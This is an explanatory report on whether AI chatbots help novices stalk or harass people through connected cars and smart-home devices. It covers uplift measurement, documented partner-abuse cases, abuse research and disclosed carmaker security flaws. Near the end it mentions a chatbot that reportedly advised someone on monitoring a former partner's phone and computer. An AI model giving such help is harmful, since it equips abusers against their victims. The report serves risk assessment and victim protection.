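# AI uplift for attacks on individuals through connected cars and home devices

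## What connected devices expose, and what AI uplift means

A connected device is a car or household product that sends data to an online service and takes commands from it. Examples include cars that an owner can start from a phone, video doorbells, thermostats, door locks, smart speakers and robot vacuums. The functions that let owners use these devices remotely also allow someone else to follow, watch or disturb a person from far away. Researchers use the term technology-facilitated abuse for the use of digital tools to monitor, harass or control another person, often a current or former partner.

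Chatbots and AI coding tools can now explain technical work and do a good deal of it themselves. This raises the question of whether they enable a novice, meaning a person without training in computer security, to harm somebody through a car or a camera when the same person could not have done so with web search, a manual and some patience. For some of these attacks, a novice can already do a great deal without AI because of the way the devices work.

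### From the phone to the car or the camera

Engineers call such products the Internet of Things, or IoT. *Foundational Cybersecurity Activities for IoT Product Manufacturers* (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, defines an IoT device as one that has a sensor or actuator for interacting with the physical world and a network interface for interacting with the digital one. A sensor picks up an image, a temperature or a position. An actuator moves or switches something, such as a door bolt or a heating valve.

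A connected device often cannot work alone. A light bulb has no screen, so its owner needs a companion app on a phone. Many products also need the manufacturer's remote service, an online system that stores or processes the device's data and links the device to the app. Some also use a hub in the home to relay messages. According to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, most customers do not distinguish between these parts and expect the whole product to be secure. That expectation is reasonable, because a weakness in the remote service can expose a device that has no flaws of its own.

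When an owner taps "lock" in a car app, the app sends the request over the internet to the carmaker's remote service. The service checks which account is logged in and which car belongs to it, then sends the command to the car over a mobile network. The car locks its doors and reports back by the same route. The owner can be in another country. The data protection notes for Porsche's *Car Remote package* describe one version of this process. The car logs in to the company's system with its vehicle identification number, and the company matches it to a user account and checks that the user is entitled to the service. Before the car's location appears, the servers and the user's phone exchange an authentication key that expires after a set time.

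All these checks concern the account, and the account holder who controls the device may not be the person who drives the car or lives with the camera. A valid login shows that somebody has the password, but not whether the driver agreed to be followed. In *Technology facilitated abuse and the security paradox*, the Cambridge researcher Alice Hutchings points out that the system verifies the purchaser's credit card, not the consent of the person under surveillance.

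In January 2024, after press reports of abusers tracking partners through shared cars, the chair of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wrote to nine carmakers and three wireless companies. The FCC's *Supporting Survivors of Domestic and Sexual Violence* (2024) summarises their replies, which give a fair picture of what a connected car account exposes. An owner or lessee typically signs a service agreement with the carmaker, which in many cases buys network access from a wireless company. Users can start the engine and run the heating or cooling remotely, and some services also show where the car is. Mercedes-Benz's *Connected Vehicle Services* page lists remote start, locking and unlocking, and a vehicle tracker. I-CAR, a training organisation for the collision repair trade, also lists status reports on battery level, the position of windows and doors, and whether the car is locked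 or moving. It also mentions remote parking, which works only when the user is nearby.

Starting a car remotely can frighten its driver, but secretly tracking its location can do more damage because it shows where a person sleeps, works and seeks help. Hutchings warns that vehicles and online accounts can reveal a new "safe" address after a separation. In the home, someone with a login may be able to watch a doorbell's live picture, listen through a smart speaker's microphone, or use a thermostat app to make a room too cold to sit in. These devices can also affect people who are not customers. Fagan and colleagues note that anyone who enters a space with connected cameras becomes part of the system by being in view.

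Carmakers differ in whether they let a driver see or stop location tracking. General Motors and Ford told the FCC that a driver could turn off location sharing from the car's own screen. Mercedes-Benz said it would need a court order to act on a request from someone who was neither the owner nor the lessee, because it had limited means of confirming such a request. Tesla's cars showed an arrow on the screen when an app requested the live location, and Honda's displayed a notice. The FCC could not tell from Hyundai's and Stellantis's replies whether their cars notified the driver. These answers date from early 2024, and settings may have changed since.

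### Login, flaw or missing information

How much skill an attacker needs depends on what the attacker already has.

Many attackers already have a login. They may own the device, pay for the account, know the password or have forced the victim to disclose it. Freed, Palmer and colleagues, in *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), call this person a "UI-bound adversary", an authenticated user who does harm through the ordinary user interface (UI). The term came from focus groups and interviews in New York with 39 survivors of partner violence and 50 professionals who work with survivors. Many of the attacks they described were unsophisticated by a security researcher's standards. Turk and Hutchings (2025), in *Spy-oT*, studied how people learn to misuse household devices and proposed an updated "Functionality-Enabled" adversary, a name that stresses what the product was built to do. Such an attacker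 needs about as much technical skill as any other customer. The manufacturer also has no bug to fix. Hutchings argues that the system cannot distinguish a parent checking that a child reached school from a partner spying on a partner, so a patch that stopped the abuse would break the feature.

An attacker without a login may depend on a security flaw, which is an error in the device, the app or the remote service that gives someone access without the account holder's permission. Technical skill matters here because someone has to find the flaw, understand it and work out what it allows. Unlike the misuse of a valid login, a flaw can be repaired, and if it is in the remote service, one repair can protect every customer.

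An attacker can use a flaw that someone else found. In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, the security writer Bruce Schneier describes a widening gap between skill and ability. The "script kiddies" of earlier decades understood little about computers but ran attack tools that others had written. Schneier expects AI to widen the gap much further, because most current models can carry out attacks with little direction, though they still do better when skilled people use them. If he is right, an attack that takes technical skill no longer requires a skilled attacker.

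Other attackers lack the information they need to begin, such as where the victim has moved or which car the victim now drives. Searching and sorting of this kind takes time and persistence more than technical training, and language models do it well. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimated how AI changes the expected damage from nine types of cyberattack. With the models of late 2025, the largest proportional increase was in phishing (deceptive messages) by amateurs. One reason for that estimate was AI's help in collecting and processing information on targeted individuals. The estimate is weak evidence, however, because the numbers for phishing came from language models playing the role of experts.

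### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

To ask what AI adds in each case, researchers use the word uplift. It means the increase in a person's chance of success with an AI model, compared with the same person using ordinary tools such as web search. Write p0 for the success rate without the model and p1 for the rate with it. Then

uplift = p1 − p0

and the same two numbers also give a ratio, p1/p0. Usage varies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term, because the word alone fixes neither the design of a study nor the quantity it estimates. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio, which allows comparison between tasks that researchers score in different units.

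An example with invented figures shows how the two measures work. One hundred novices attempt a task that depends on a security flaw without using a model, and a matched group attempts it with one. Two similar groups of people who already have a login try to look up a car's location.

| Invented example | Succeed without a model | Succeed with a model | Difference (p1 − p0) | Ratio (p1/p0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
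| 100 novices who need a flaw | 5 | 20 | 15 percentage points | 4.0 |
| 100 people with a login | 95 | 97 | 2 percentage points | 1.02 |

The model makes novices four times as likely to succeed but barely helps people who have a login. This difference comes mostly from how often each group succeeds without the model, rather than from how capable the model is. If a group's success rate without the model is p0, the model can raise it by at most 1 − p0 and multiply it by at most 1/p0, because no success rate can exceed 100%. For people with a login, those limits are 5 percentage points and about 1.05, so even a perfect assistant could add almost nothing to what they could already do by opening the app. For novices, the success rate could rise by up to 95 points.

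Chance would also make these gains uncertain if they came from a real trial. The 95% confidence interval would be about 6 to 24 points for the novices and roughly −3 to 7 points for the login group, whose result would be compatible with no effect or even a slight hindrance.

Neither measure is enough by itself. A rise from 1 success in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000 also has a ratio of four, but it adds only three successes per thousand attempts. Where nobody succeeds without help, p0 is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. The flag is useful, but the ratio is infinite whether one aided attempt in a hundred succeeds or ninety do. They also suggest that trials be large enough to detect a worrying effect, and give a fivefold increase as an example. The invented novices, at fourfold, would fall below that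 threshold. A fivefold increase is also impossible wherever more than one person in five can already do the task, so abuse by people with logins will never reach that threshold, however common it becomes.

The uplift estimate depends on p0, the unaided group's success rate, which is easy to get wrong. If that group has no access to search engines or documentation, p0 comes out too low and the model looks more dangerous than it is. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving the unaided group all the usual resources. They also recommend a run in which the AI works alone, to find out whether the person contributed anything or merely passed on the model's output. They criticize red-team reports, which record deliberate attempts to draw harmful answers out of a model, for rarely including a baseline. A harmful answer shows that the model will produce the text, but it doesn't measure p1 or p1 − p0.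 Measurements on real novices exist, but they cover computer attacks in general rather than attacks on cars and homes specifically.

### How many people try, and how long it takes

A success rate describes one attempt. The harm in a whole population also depends on how many attempts people make and how bad each success is. Murray and colleagues build their estimates from four factors:

expected harm per year = people who try × attempts per person per year × chance of success × harm per success

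They call a rise in the chance of success "efficacy uplift" and a rise in the total number of attempts "volume uplift". A model can produce volume uplift without efficacy uplift. In another invented example, 1,000 people with logins each try once a year and succeed 95% of the time, for 950 successes. Raising the success rate to 97% adds 20 successes. Keeping it at 95% but drawing in 200 more people, perhaps because a chatbot spared them some tedious reading, adds 190.

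The number of people attempting each attack can also reverse the ranking in the table. If 10,000 people with logins try and each gains 2 percentage points in success rate, AI produces 200 additional successes. If 1,000 novices try and each gains 15 points, it produces 150. So even when small uplift on an easy task gives reason to doubt that AI made the attack possible, AI may still add harm.

Schneier suggests that long professional training instils norms along with skill, which is one reason murderous doctors are rare. The additional people might be those who gain the ability without the training, and so without the norms. That argument fits attacks through security flaws better than it fits a jealous partner with a password, because using a password never required training.

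*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which works through a hypothetical biological threat, treats the chance of success as a function of the hours a person spends trying, and defines uplift as a difference in yearly risk instead of a difference in success rates. Time also matters for attacks on cars and cameras. Someone who would succeed after a weekend's work may give up after an hour, so a model that shortens the work raises p1 under a one-hour limit but leaves it unchanged under a two-day limit. A trial therefore has to state its time limit so that readers can interpret its p0 and p1.

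Attackers differ in how they use the saved time. If a job shrinks from ten hours to one, an extortionist can go after ten people instead of one. An abuser fixed on a single person would more likely spend the hours watching that person more closely. The formula handles the abuser's case badly, because more watching might count as more attempts or as worse harm, and Murray and colleagues measure harm in dollars of economic damage per year, a unit made for ransomware and data theft. They also advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. In their models, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest source of change, partly because more attempts raise the risk of detection by the police. An account holder who checks a car's location through the ordinary app runs much less of that risk.

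## Abuse by partners who already have access

### Three cars in the United States

In September 2022, after a fight that turned violent, Christine Dowdall left her home in Covington, Louisiana, and drove her Mercedes-Benz sedan five hours to her daughter's house. Her husband, an agent of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, called and texted her hundreds of times. Hill (2023), a New York Times reporter, describes what followed in *Your Car Is Tracking You. Abusive Partners May Be, Too*. An unfamiliar message about a location service began appearing on the car's display. The second time Dowdall saw it, she photographed it, looked up the service's name online and realised that her husband was tracking her. Until then she had used the Mercedes app only to pay the car loan. One night, while she was visiting a male friend, her husband sent the friend a thumbs-up emoji. According to the detective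 on the case, a nearby camera recorded her husband's car.

Dowdall made the loan payments, but the loan and the title were in her husband's name because he had the better credit score. When she asked Mercedes to remove his access, its representatives replied that he was the customer and would keep it. By then she had a restraining order against him and had been granted sole use of the car during the divorce. The detective, Kelly Downey of the Bossier Parish Sheriff's Office, contacted the company more than a dozen times without result. Mercedes did not respond to a search warrant either, so Downey looked for evidence in the husband's internet records, which showed that he was using the app. Eventually Dowdall paid an independent mechanic $400 to disable the tracking, which also disabled the navigation system and the emergency call button.

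Downey had seen the same problem in an earlier case, in which a woman's husband kept switching on her Lexus in the middle of the night while it was in her garage. Downey could not get that carmaker to end his access, and the woman sold the car.

The San Francisco case is much better documented because the woman sued. Reuters' *An abused wife took on Tesla over tracking tech. She lost* draws on the court records. The couple bought a Tesla Model X in January 2016. According to the lawsuit, the husband made himself the account administrator and listed his wife as an additional driver, so she could not remove him without his password. They separated in August 2018. She alleged that over the following months she returned to the car to find its doors open, its suspension settings changed or its charging turned off. Hill adds that she complained of heating on hot days and cold air on cold days,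 and of the lights and horn going off in a parking garage. She also said that her husband had used the car's location to find the new home she was trying to keep secret from him.

In 2018 she began asking Tesla to provide its remote-access records and end her husband's access. Tesla replied that it could not remove a co-owner whose name was still on the title. Service centre staff tried to disconnect the car from the internet but failed. In 2020 she went to the police, visibly shaken, and reported finding a baseball bat in the back seat, one her husband had once used to threaten her. When a police sergeant asked Tesla for data that May, a service manager replied that the logs were available only within seven days of the events they recorded, and the investigation stalled.

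The husband denied under oath that he had tracked or harassed her through the car. Tesla relied on his denials, argued that she had no proof, and pointed out that the restraining order did not require the company to do anything. It also noted that the app could not do some of what she described, such as play songs with disturbing lyrics while she drove. In 2022 Judge Curtis Karnow released Tesla from the case. He wrote that both spouses had a right to use the technology, and that he could not see how a carmaker was meant to tell a true complaint from one invented by a jilted partner. The couple settled in 2023, so no court decided whether the husband had misused the car. But a family court judge had found the wife credible about the violence in the marriage and the husband less so.

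Karnow had a point about fabricated complaints, since customer service staff are poorly placed to judge disputes between spouses. But some remedies don't require anyone to decide who is telling the truth. One is the General Motors setting that stops location sharing, which Reuters reports is available to drivers who do not own the car. Another would have been keeping access records for longer than a week. Tesla argued that the woman lacked proof, but its own logs would have been the best evidence either way, and she had started asking for them more than a year before the police did.

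The industry knew about the danger by 2021, when the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group that Tesla does not belong to, cited spousal violence as a reason why California should not make carmakers hand over location data in most cases. It argued that an owner might request data about somebody else who drove the car.

### A conviction in Sydney

In a more recent case, a court in western Sydney convicted a businessman on 9 September 2026 of 30 domestic violence offences against his former partner, some of them committed through her car. Tech Times UK's *Woman's Abusive Ex Remotely Controlled Her Tesla's Speed, Temperature and Locks* (2026) quotes the police records. On 1 November 2025 the woman noticed that someone had added a parental-control profile, and from then on she could not control the car's settings. Between 6 and 12 November her former partner repeatedly switched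 the cabin between extreme cold and extreme heat. He also cut the car's top speed to 40 kilometres an hour, which the police called a significant safety problem on the road. He had already followed her in another vehicle and shouted that he was in her car and in her maps.

He pleaded guilty and received two years and three months in prison, with a minimum of 15 months. The sentence covers four years of abuse that included choking and threats about her child, so it doesn't indicate what a court would impose for misuse of an app alone. The case does establish that a former partner can in practice take over a driver's settings from a distance and use them to put her at risk, which the San Francisco lawsuit left open. It also complicates the picture of abusers as legal owners, because the police records call the car the victim's but describe the man as the only person with access to its controls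 through the app.

Carmakers' responses may not have changed much. A month later, Tech Times UK's *Woman Says Ex Used BMW's App to Stalk Her* (2026) reported a woman's allegations that her former husband tracked her and operated her car through BMW's app, and that the dealership told her to buy another car. The Lexus owner in Louisiana had also found no solution except a new car.

### Cameras, doorbells, thermostats, locks and speakers

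Unlike a car, a thermostat or speaker has no title document naming its owner, and everyone in the house uses it, so couples seldom discuss who should control it until they separate.

The most detailed account of what happens then comes from Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*. Between June 2022 and April 2023 they interviewed 20 people in the American Midwest and Northeast. Three were survivors of partner abuse. The other 17 were advocates, meaning people such as case managers and attorneys who support survivors. Together they described 39 instances, where an instance was one survivor, one device and one type of abuse. The researchers sorted what they heard into five types, some with several patterns:

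| Type of abuse | Pattern | Participants who described it (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Audio and video surveillance | Hidden cameras in the home | 13 |
| | Cameras, doorbells or baby monitors the survivor knew about | 11 |
| | Access to known cameras kept after moving out | 4 |
| Location tracking | Hidden trackers in cars, bags or toys | 14 |
| | Activity records from alarms, garage doors or lights | 5 |
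| | The car's own app | 1 |
| Data tracking | Viewing history, browsing or calendars | 3 |
| Harassment through the home | Temperature, lights, sound or screens | 7 |
| Restriction of access | Devices cut off, or the survivor locked out | 2 |

Fourteen of the 20 participants had come across somebody hiding a tracker, but only one had come across abuse through the car's own app. The researchers warn that the exact numbers mean little with so few participants, and more cars have gained apps since. Still, an abuser who wants to know where a car is can buy a cheap tracker and doesn't need the car to be connected. The Mercedes and Tesla cases were new in that nobody had to plant a device.

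Survivors' experiences at home resembled the car cases. Flickering lights kept one survivor awake, and the changing temperature raised her energy bill. One abuser learned from a smart speaker when his victim would be at the grocery store and confronted her there. Another changed the code on a shared lock, locking the victim out of her own home. The study takes its title from a survivor's description of cameras, a garage door and an alarm system that together recorded whenever she came or went.

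As in San Francisco, proof was scarce. Most participants knew of a case in which the abuse was obvious to the victim but the device held no evidence of it. One advocate described a woman whose partner was harassing her with a thermostat. Nobody else had control of it, but she couldn't prove that he was doing it. Few devices notify the household when a particular user changes a setting. Abusers also lied. One survivor believed her partner when he said the video doorbell was not on his phone, until she checked the settings and found his phone on the list of authorised devices.

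Outside help was uneven. The police helped several survivors find trackers on their vehicles or cameras in their homes, and a Wi-Fi technician found hidden cameras for another. But about half of the participants knew of searches by mechanics or other services that found nothing, which did not reassure people who still felt watched. Many survivors were also dealing with a divorce, a custody dispute or a house move, so learning to connect a router had to wait.

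For *Abuse Vectors* (2023), the same team, Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, ran 25,000 Google searches in October 2021 and collected 70,399 pages. They used software to filter out irrelevant pages, examined 320 by hand and found 162 that discussed people using connected devices against one another. The pages covered 32 types of device. Partners were by far the most common target, and video surveillance appeared in 94 pages, more than any other kind of spying.

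The researchers derived four categories of abuse from these pages. If the victim does not know where the device is, the category is covert spying. If the victim does know but the abuser neither owns nor shares the device, it is unauthorized access, as when a former partner who has moved out can still control the thermostat. When the abuser owns or shares the device, the category depends on which function the abuse relies on. Abuse through the device's main function, such as watching a partner through a security camera, is called intended use. Abuse through a side function that the product could do without is called repurposing.

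Each category needs a different fix. Better tools for finding hidden devices help against covert spying, and making old users easier to remove helps against unauthorized access. Manufacturers can counter repurposing by restricting or removing the side function. Abuse through a device's intended use is the hardest to address, since removing the main function would leave nothing to sell. The researchers place cars in that category, which seems questionable. They define a device's main function as one it would be useless without, and a car still drives when nobody can see its location from a phone. If remote tracking is a side function, carmakers can limit it more than the category implies.

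The Australian legal scholar Katharine Kemp comes close to that conclusion, arguing that some functions bring so much risk for so little benefit that carmakers should not offer them at all. She and Emma Buxton-Namisnyk, her colleague at the University of New South Wales, examined 15 car brands sold in Australia. Australasian Lawyer's *Connected cars pose domestic and family violence risks, UNSW report warns* (2026) reports that 87% of the brands offered remote unlocking or access, and 80% offered remote control of lights and climate.

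A research group led by Leonie Tanczer at University College London interviewed advocates about abuse through household devices. According to a summary by Stephenson and colleagues, the group found that abusers used doorbells, cameras, thermostats and baby monitors to spy on or harass partners, then denied it so that the victims doubted their own perceptions. Often the abuser had set up the devices, which made it hard for anyone else to remove his access. *Safeguarding the "Internet of Things" for Victim-Survivors of Domestic and Family Violence* (Brown, Harkin and Tanczer, 2024) reports an "abusability" analysis of 13 connected devices, which assessed how easily a person could use each one against someone else in the home. The paper identifies weaknesses that recurred across devices and concludes that manufacturers could reduce many of the opportunities for misuse at low cost.

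Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reports in *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* (2026) that the web and app portals people use to manage their devices often had weak protection and did not alert users to login attempts. An abuser could therefore sign in unnoticed and change who had access. Alerting users whenever somebody logs in or adds a user would be a modest fix.

### How common it is

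Nobody knows how many people suffer this kind of abuse through a car or household device. There are good figures for technology-facilitated abuse as a whole, and they are high.

In a representative survey of more than 4,500 Australian adults, 51% had experienced technology-facilitated abuse in their lives, and 37% of those said it came from a current or former partner. That works out to about 19% of all adults. eSafety was still using these figures in May 2026, although the study was published in 2023. eSafety also warns that Australian safety surveys tend to cover single incidents and so miss patterns of control that build up over time.

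The newest figures come from a survey of 175 professionals at women's shelters and counselling services in Germany, published by an advocacy group in late 2026. The professionals estimated that about half of the women they had seen in the previous four weeks had faced abuse involving technology. *Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026), a summary by the Taiwan-based community anoni.net, also gives the methods. For every 100 consultations that involved technology, the professionals mentioned abusers' use of women's accounts or phones 91.2 times, Bluetooth trackers 6.3 times, and hidden monitoring software on phones 2.8 times. One consultation could involve several methods, so these figures are not percentages of consultations.

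The German numbers are estimates by staff, and staff with an interest in the subject may have been more likely to answer. According to the survey, the numbers are probably too low because some professionals don't recognise technical abuse and some victims are ashamed to mention it. The summary doesn't count abuse through cars or home devices separately. Some of it may be included in the largest category, since a stolen login to a general account can also give access to a camera or speaker, but the figures don't show whether it is.

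Referrals to the British charity Refuge's specialist team for technology-facilitated and economic abuse rose 62%, from 512 in 2024 to 829 in 2025, according to The Independent's *Abuse involving smartwatches and rings rising at 'alarming' rate, charity warns*. Kiera Brodie, who leads training in the team, puts the increase at 78% between the financial years 2024/25 and 2025/26. In *Lessons from the Frontline*, she adds that reports of hidden surveillance and misused household devices keep growing, but gives no figures. Referrals also depend on how many people have heard of the team and how many staff can take calls, so abuse itself may not have risen by the same amount.

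The evidence for cars is thinner still. eSafety reports in an advisory on connected devices that frontline workers are describing more abuse through connected cars, but it says comprehensive data does not exist. Reuters looked into two cases involving Teslas in 2023, learned of at least one more from an employee's testimony, and could not estimate the total. The Australian study of 15 brands shows how many people could be exposed, but it did not count victims.

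Estimating how much harm an AI model adds requires knowing how many people attempt such abuse now and how often they succeed. The figures for cars and homes supply neither number. If abuse through cars rises over the next few years, the spread of connected cars could explain the rise even if chatbots contributed nothing. *Design failures make smart cars a new weapon for violent partners*, from the regulator eSafety, cites an estimate that more than 90% of new cars sold in Australia will have built-in connectivity by 2031.

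### Why skill hardly mattered

In the car cases, the men's control came from legal ownership and how the accounts were set up. Dowdall's husband held the title. The San Francisco husband was a co-owner and had the administrator's password, and either would have been enough to keep him connected. Tesla and Mercedes both decided who kept access by the name on the title, and neither a restraining order nor a grant of sole use changed that. Dowdall's husband may have learned something about investigating people in his job, but he needed only a phone and a login to do what he did with the Mercedes.

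Whoever installs a home device usually has the most control over it. Stephenson and colleagues note that many products have a single administrator account. One partner often sets up everything, and the other may never have opened the app. Half of the participants in the interview study said that people stop noticing devices that have always been there. Adam Dodge, a former family lawyer who now trains people in digital safety, told Hill that most of the victims he had talked to did not know their car was connected to an app.

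This access often continues after a separation. A person who moves out loses their keys, but their logins keep working until somebody removes them. In one story in the web study, a man changed the password on his video doorbell twice and his former partner could still get in. The manufacturer stated that the former partner's access should have ended within an hour. A flaw in how the product handled old sessions let the former partner keep access without having to attack anything. Some places now give survivors a legal right to have an abuser's access removed.

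Most of the documented abuse took little technical skill. The German survey also suggests this, with about 33 mentions of somebody using an account or a phone for each mention of hidden phone software. Victims often lacked the skill they needed to respond. They had to work out what a strange message meant, search through settings, ask for logs within a week and find a mechanic who could disconnect a car.

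This finding calls for caution because cases come to light when an abuser gives himself away, by sending an emoji, setting off an alarm or boasting in the street. An abuser with technical ability who kept quiet might never appear in a newspaper or an advocate's files. ITPro's *How tech traps domestic abuse victims* quotes a specialist who described some technically adept abusers who spent time compromising devices and networks so that they could continue the abuse after the victim had cut them off. The evidence supports the claim that abusers can do serious harm without skill, which is the part that bears on AI, but it cannot show that skilled abuse is rare.

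### Could a model still help?

If an abuser already has the login, a model can do little to help him get in, but he might use it to learn what he can do with that access. Most people use a fraction of what their devices offer, and eSafety notes that many functions of smart devices are poorly understood. In the Sydney case, the man used restrictions built for parents, which a couple without a teenage driver would have no reason to look at. These restrictions put his victim in more danger than a map of her movements alone would have. Nothing in the published account suggests that he had help from a chatbot. But a less curious man with the same access might never have found the restrictions on his own, and a model could point him to them even if he asked only a vague question.

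An abusive partner could look up these functions without AI, because manufacturers describe them in manuals and help pages to encourage customers to use them. Stephenson and colleagues considered whether their own paper might give abusers ideas and observed that anyone could find the same information through Google. Their searches support this. Of the 25 pages that turned up most often, 12 discussed the deliberate misuse of connected devices. When they repeated the searches on a second search engine and analysed 56 more pages, they found only one method that was new to them. The publicly described methods seem to be fairly few and easy to find, and a model trained on the same web would mostly repeat them.

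That answer is strong but incomplete, because it depends on what counts as success. In the earlier invented example, a model added only 2 percentage points for people with a login, because nearly all of them could find a car's location without the model. If success instead means discovering, within an hour, a harmful function they had not known about, perhaps 40 in 100 would manage it with a search engine and 60 with a model, an uplift of 20 points. The people, the car and the login are the same in both cases. A researcher who measured only access would report almost no uplift and would miss that the model had made some of these abusers more dangerous. In the formula for expected harm, the model would have raised the harm per success but barely changed the chance of success.

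None of the studies of household abuse described here ran such a comparison, so the size of this effect is a guess. eSafety warns that chatbots could help abusers misuse smart devices, but its example is a chatbot that reportedly gave advice on monitoring a former partner's phone and computer, not on controlling a car or thermostat. For cars and home devices, the effect is probably real for some people but small for most, given how much harm abusers did with the functions they already knew.

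The victim may gain more than the abuser from the same explanation. Dowdall did not know that her app could show the car's location, and many of the people in the interview study did not know where to begin looking. They were unlikely to succeed without help, so a model that answers them well has more room to improve their chances. But information alone is not always enough. Dowdall found out what was happening by searching for a name that appeared on her dashboard, and she still needed Mercedes to act.

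When a victim manages to remove an abuser's access, he loses the login that made technical skill unnecessary. To get back in, he needs a password he can guess, a device he left behind, or a security flaw. Technical help from a model could make the most difference at this point, for an abuser who could not have managed alone.

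## Security flaws in carmakers' remote services

An abuser who has lost his login, or never had one, might still reach a car through a security flaw in the carmaker's remote service. Researchers have found flaws that gave remote control of cars from about a dozen brands. They tested the flaws on their own cars or with an owner's consent and reported them to the companies. Almost everything publicly known about such attacks comes from this research rather than from crimes.

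### The Jeep on the highway

In July 2015, WIRED published Andy Greenberg's account of driving a Jeep Cherokee at 70 miles an hour on a St. Louis highway while two researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, interfered with it from miles away. Greenberg, who had agreed to this, told PBS News Hour that they blasted the stereo, turned on the windshield wipers and shut off the engine. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* attributes the loss of power to a cut transmission, and adds that the researchers later disabled the brakes and that the Jeep ended up in a ditch.

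Miller was a security engineer at Twitter, and Valasek directed security intelligence at IOActive, a security company. In 2013, they jerked the steering wheel of a Toyota Prius and disabled the brakes of a Ford Escape using laptops wired to the cars' computers (GBH, 2015). That method posed little threat to most drivers because the attacker had to sit in the car, but in 2015 Miller and Valasek needed only a mobile connection.

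In Compliance Magazine's *Chrysler Recalls 1.4 Million Vehicles to Prevent Wireless Carjacking* reports that Miller and Valasek first warned Chrysler in the October before the recall. The recall came within days of the WIRED article and covered 1.4 million vehicles from model years 2013 to 2015 that had a particular touchscreen. eWeek reported that Fiat Chrysler blocked this type of remote manipulation at the network level and sent owners a USB device with a software update for the car. The company knew of no incident apart from the demonstration and had received no complaints or warranty claims. It also hinted that manipulating a vehicle remotely without authorisation was a crime, though Miller and Valasek owned the Jeep they used.

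### Kia and Subaru

Nine years after the Jeep flaw, which was in the car itself, a group that included the security researcher Sam Curry found that a weakness in a website could expose millions of cars without anyone tampering with their software.

*Hacking Kia* describes a flaw that Curry's group discovered on 11 June 2024. Starting from a license plate, an attacker could take control of a Kia's remote functions in about 30 seconds. On most recent models, the attacker could locate the car, lock and unlock it, start and stop the engine, and sound the horn. Some models also exposed a camera, while several older ones exposed only their location. The attacker could also obtain the owner's name, phone number, email address and home address, and become a second user of the car without the owner being notified. The flaw affected any Kia with the necessary hardware, even without an active subscription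 to the connected service. SecurityWeek's headline was *Millions of Kia Cars Were Vulnerable to Remote Hacking*.

Kia took about nine weeks to fix the flaw. Curry's group reported it on the day they found it, followed up several times, and heard on 14 August that a fix was in place and being tested. The group published its findings in September after checking the fix. Kia told the researchers that nobody had exploited the flaw maliciously.

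*Hacking Subaru* describes how, that November, Curry and Shubham Shah, who co-founded the security company Assetnote, found a flaw in a website for Subaru's employees. The flaw gave access to every customer account in the United States, Canada and Japan. Like the Kia flaw, it allowed a stranger to locate, unlock and start a car. It also exposed emergency contacts, billing details and records of calls to customer support.

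It also exposed a year of location history. The system had recorded the car's position, accurate to within five metres, each time the engine started, and Curry retrieved about 1,600 points for his mother's car. TechSpot reports that this disturbed him more than the ability to unlock doors or start the ignition. The location history is also more dangerous in stalking cases, because a stalker with a year of positions would know a woman's routine without having followed her, and she couldn't undo that by switching off tracking afterwards.

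Subaru fixed the flaw about 16 hours after receiving the report. Curry, who published his findings in January 2025, says nobody had exploited it maliciously.

An attacker could look up a Subaru using the owner's last name and ZIP code, or an email address, phone number or license plate. A former partner would already know most of these, while a car thief would have to find them out. The usual advice to survivors, such as changing the password or removing an old user, would not have helped against these flaws because they let an attacker bypass the account altogether. Kia drivers were vulnerable even if their subscription had lapsed.

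Curry was more worried by how much Subaru's staff could see than by the flaw. He writes that an 18-year-old employee in Texas can look up the billing details of a car in California without setting off any alarm, because such lookups are part of the job. The repair shut out strangers but, as far as his account shows, did not reduce what employees could look up. An abuser who works for a carmaker, or knows someone who does, might therefore not need a flaw.

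### Dealers and login systems

Car dealers have similar powers over customers' cars. In 2025 the researcher Eaton Zveare disclosed a flaw in the login checks of one carmaker's dealer portal. The account he obtained gave him access to more than 1,000 dealers across the United States, according to a TechCrunch report quoted on Slashdot. He could look up customers and link a car to a new app account. CyberInsider reports that he could then unlock doors and start engines, which he tested on a friend's car with the friend's consent. The portal also gave access to tracking data for the dealers' loan cars. Zveare did not name the carmaker, which told him it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before.

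The most serious recent disclosure came on 7 November 2026, when Shah and Curry (2026) reported in *Hacking Two Automakers* a flaw in the systems that handled customer logins for two carmakers. The flaw would have let them log in as any customer of the affected systems and do anything the owner's app could do, including locating the car, unlocking it, and starting and stopping the engine. The systems served customers in several regions, but the two men tested the whole attack only on American accounts and cars. They had previously found ways into cars from ten other brands, including Honda, Nissan, Hyundai, Ford and Porsche, but neither had managed to control a car from these two companies.

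Both carmakers fixed the flaw within about two hours of hearing about it and asked the researchers not to name them. Shah and Curry would normally have resisted, but agreed because they did not want to take up security staff's time in a busy period. Their reasoning is understandable, but the carmakers' anonymity means that owners of these cars cannot tell whether the flaw ever exposed them. According to *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* (Mascellino, 2026), an owner would have stayed logged in to the app as usual while somebody else controlled the account.

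### Flaws that reach every owner, and flaws that need closeness

More than a third of the software flaws in connected cars are in outside apps, websites and cloud services, according to a Swedish university study described in *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* (McRae, 2026). Many of the others are in the vehicle or equipment fitted to it, and some of those can be exploited only at close range.

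A recent example is a car alarm called KARR. Researchers at the University of California San Diego estimate that dealers across the United States installed it in more than two million vehicles. *Vulnerabilities in Car Anti-Theft Device* (Schneier, 2026) reported their findings in August. An attacker within Bluetooth range could silently unlock the car, turn off the alarm, honk the horn or disable the ignition. Dealers sell the device as a paid upgrade, but UC San Diego notes that it stays active even if the buyer declines, so some drivers may not know they have it.

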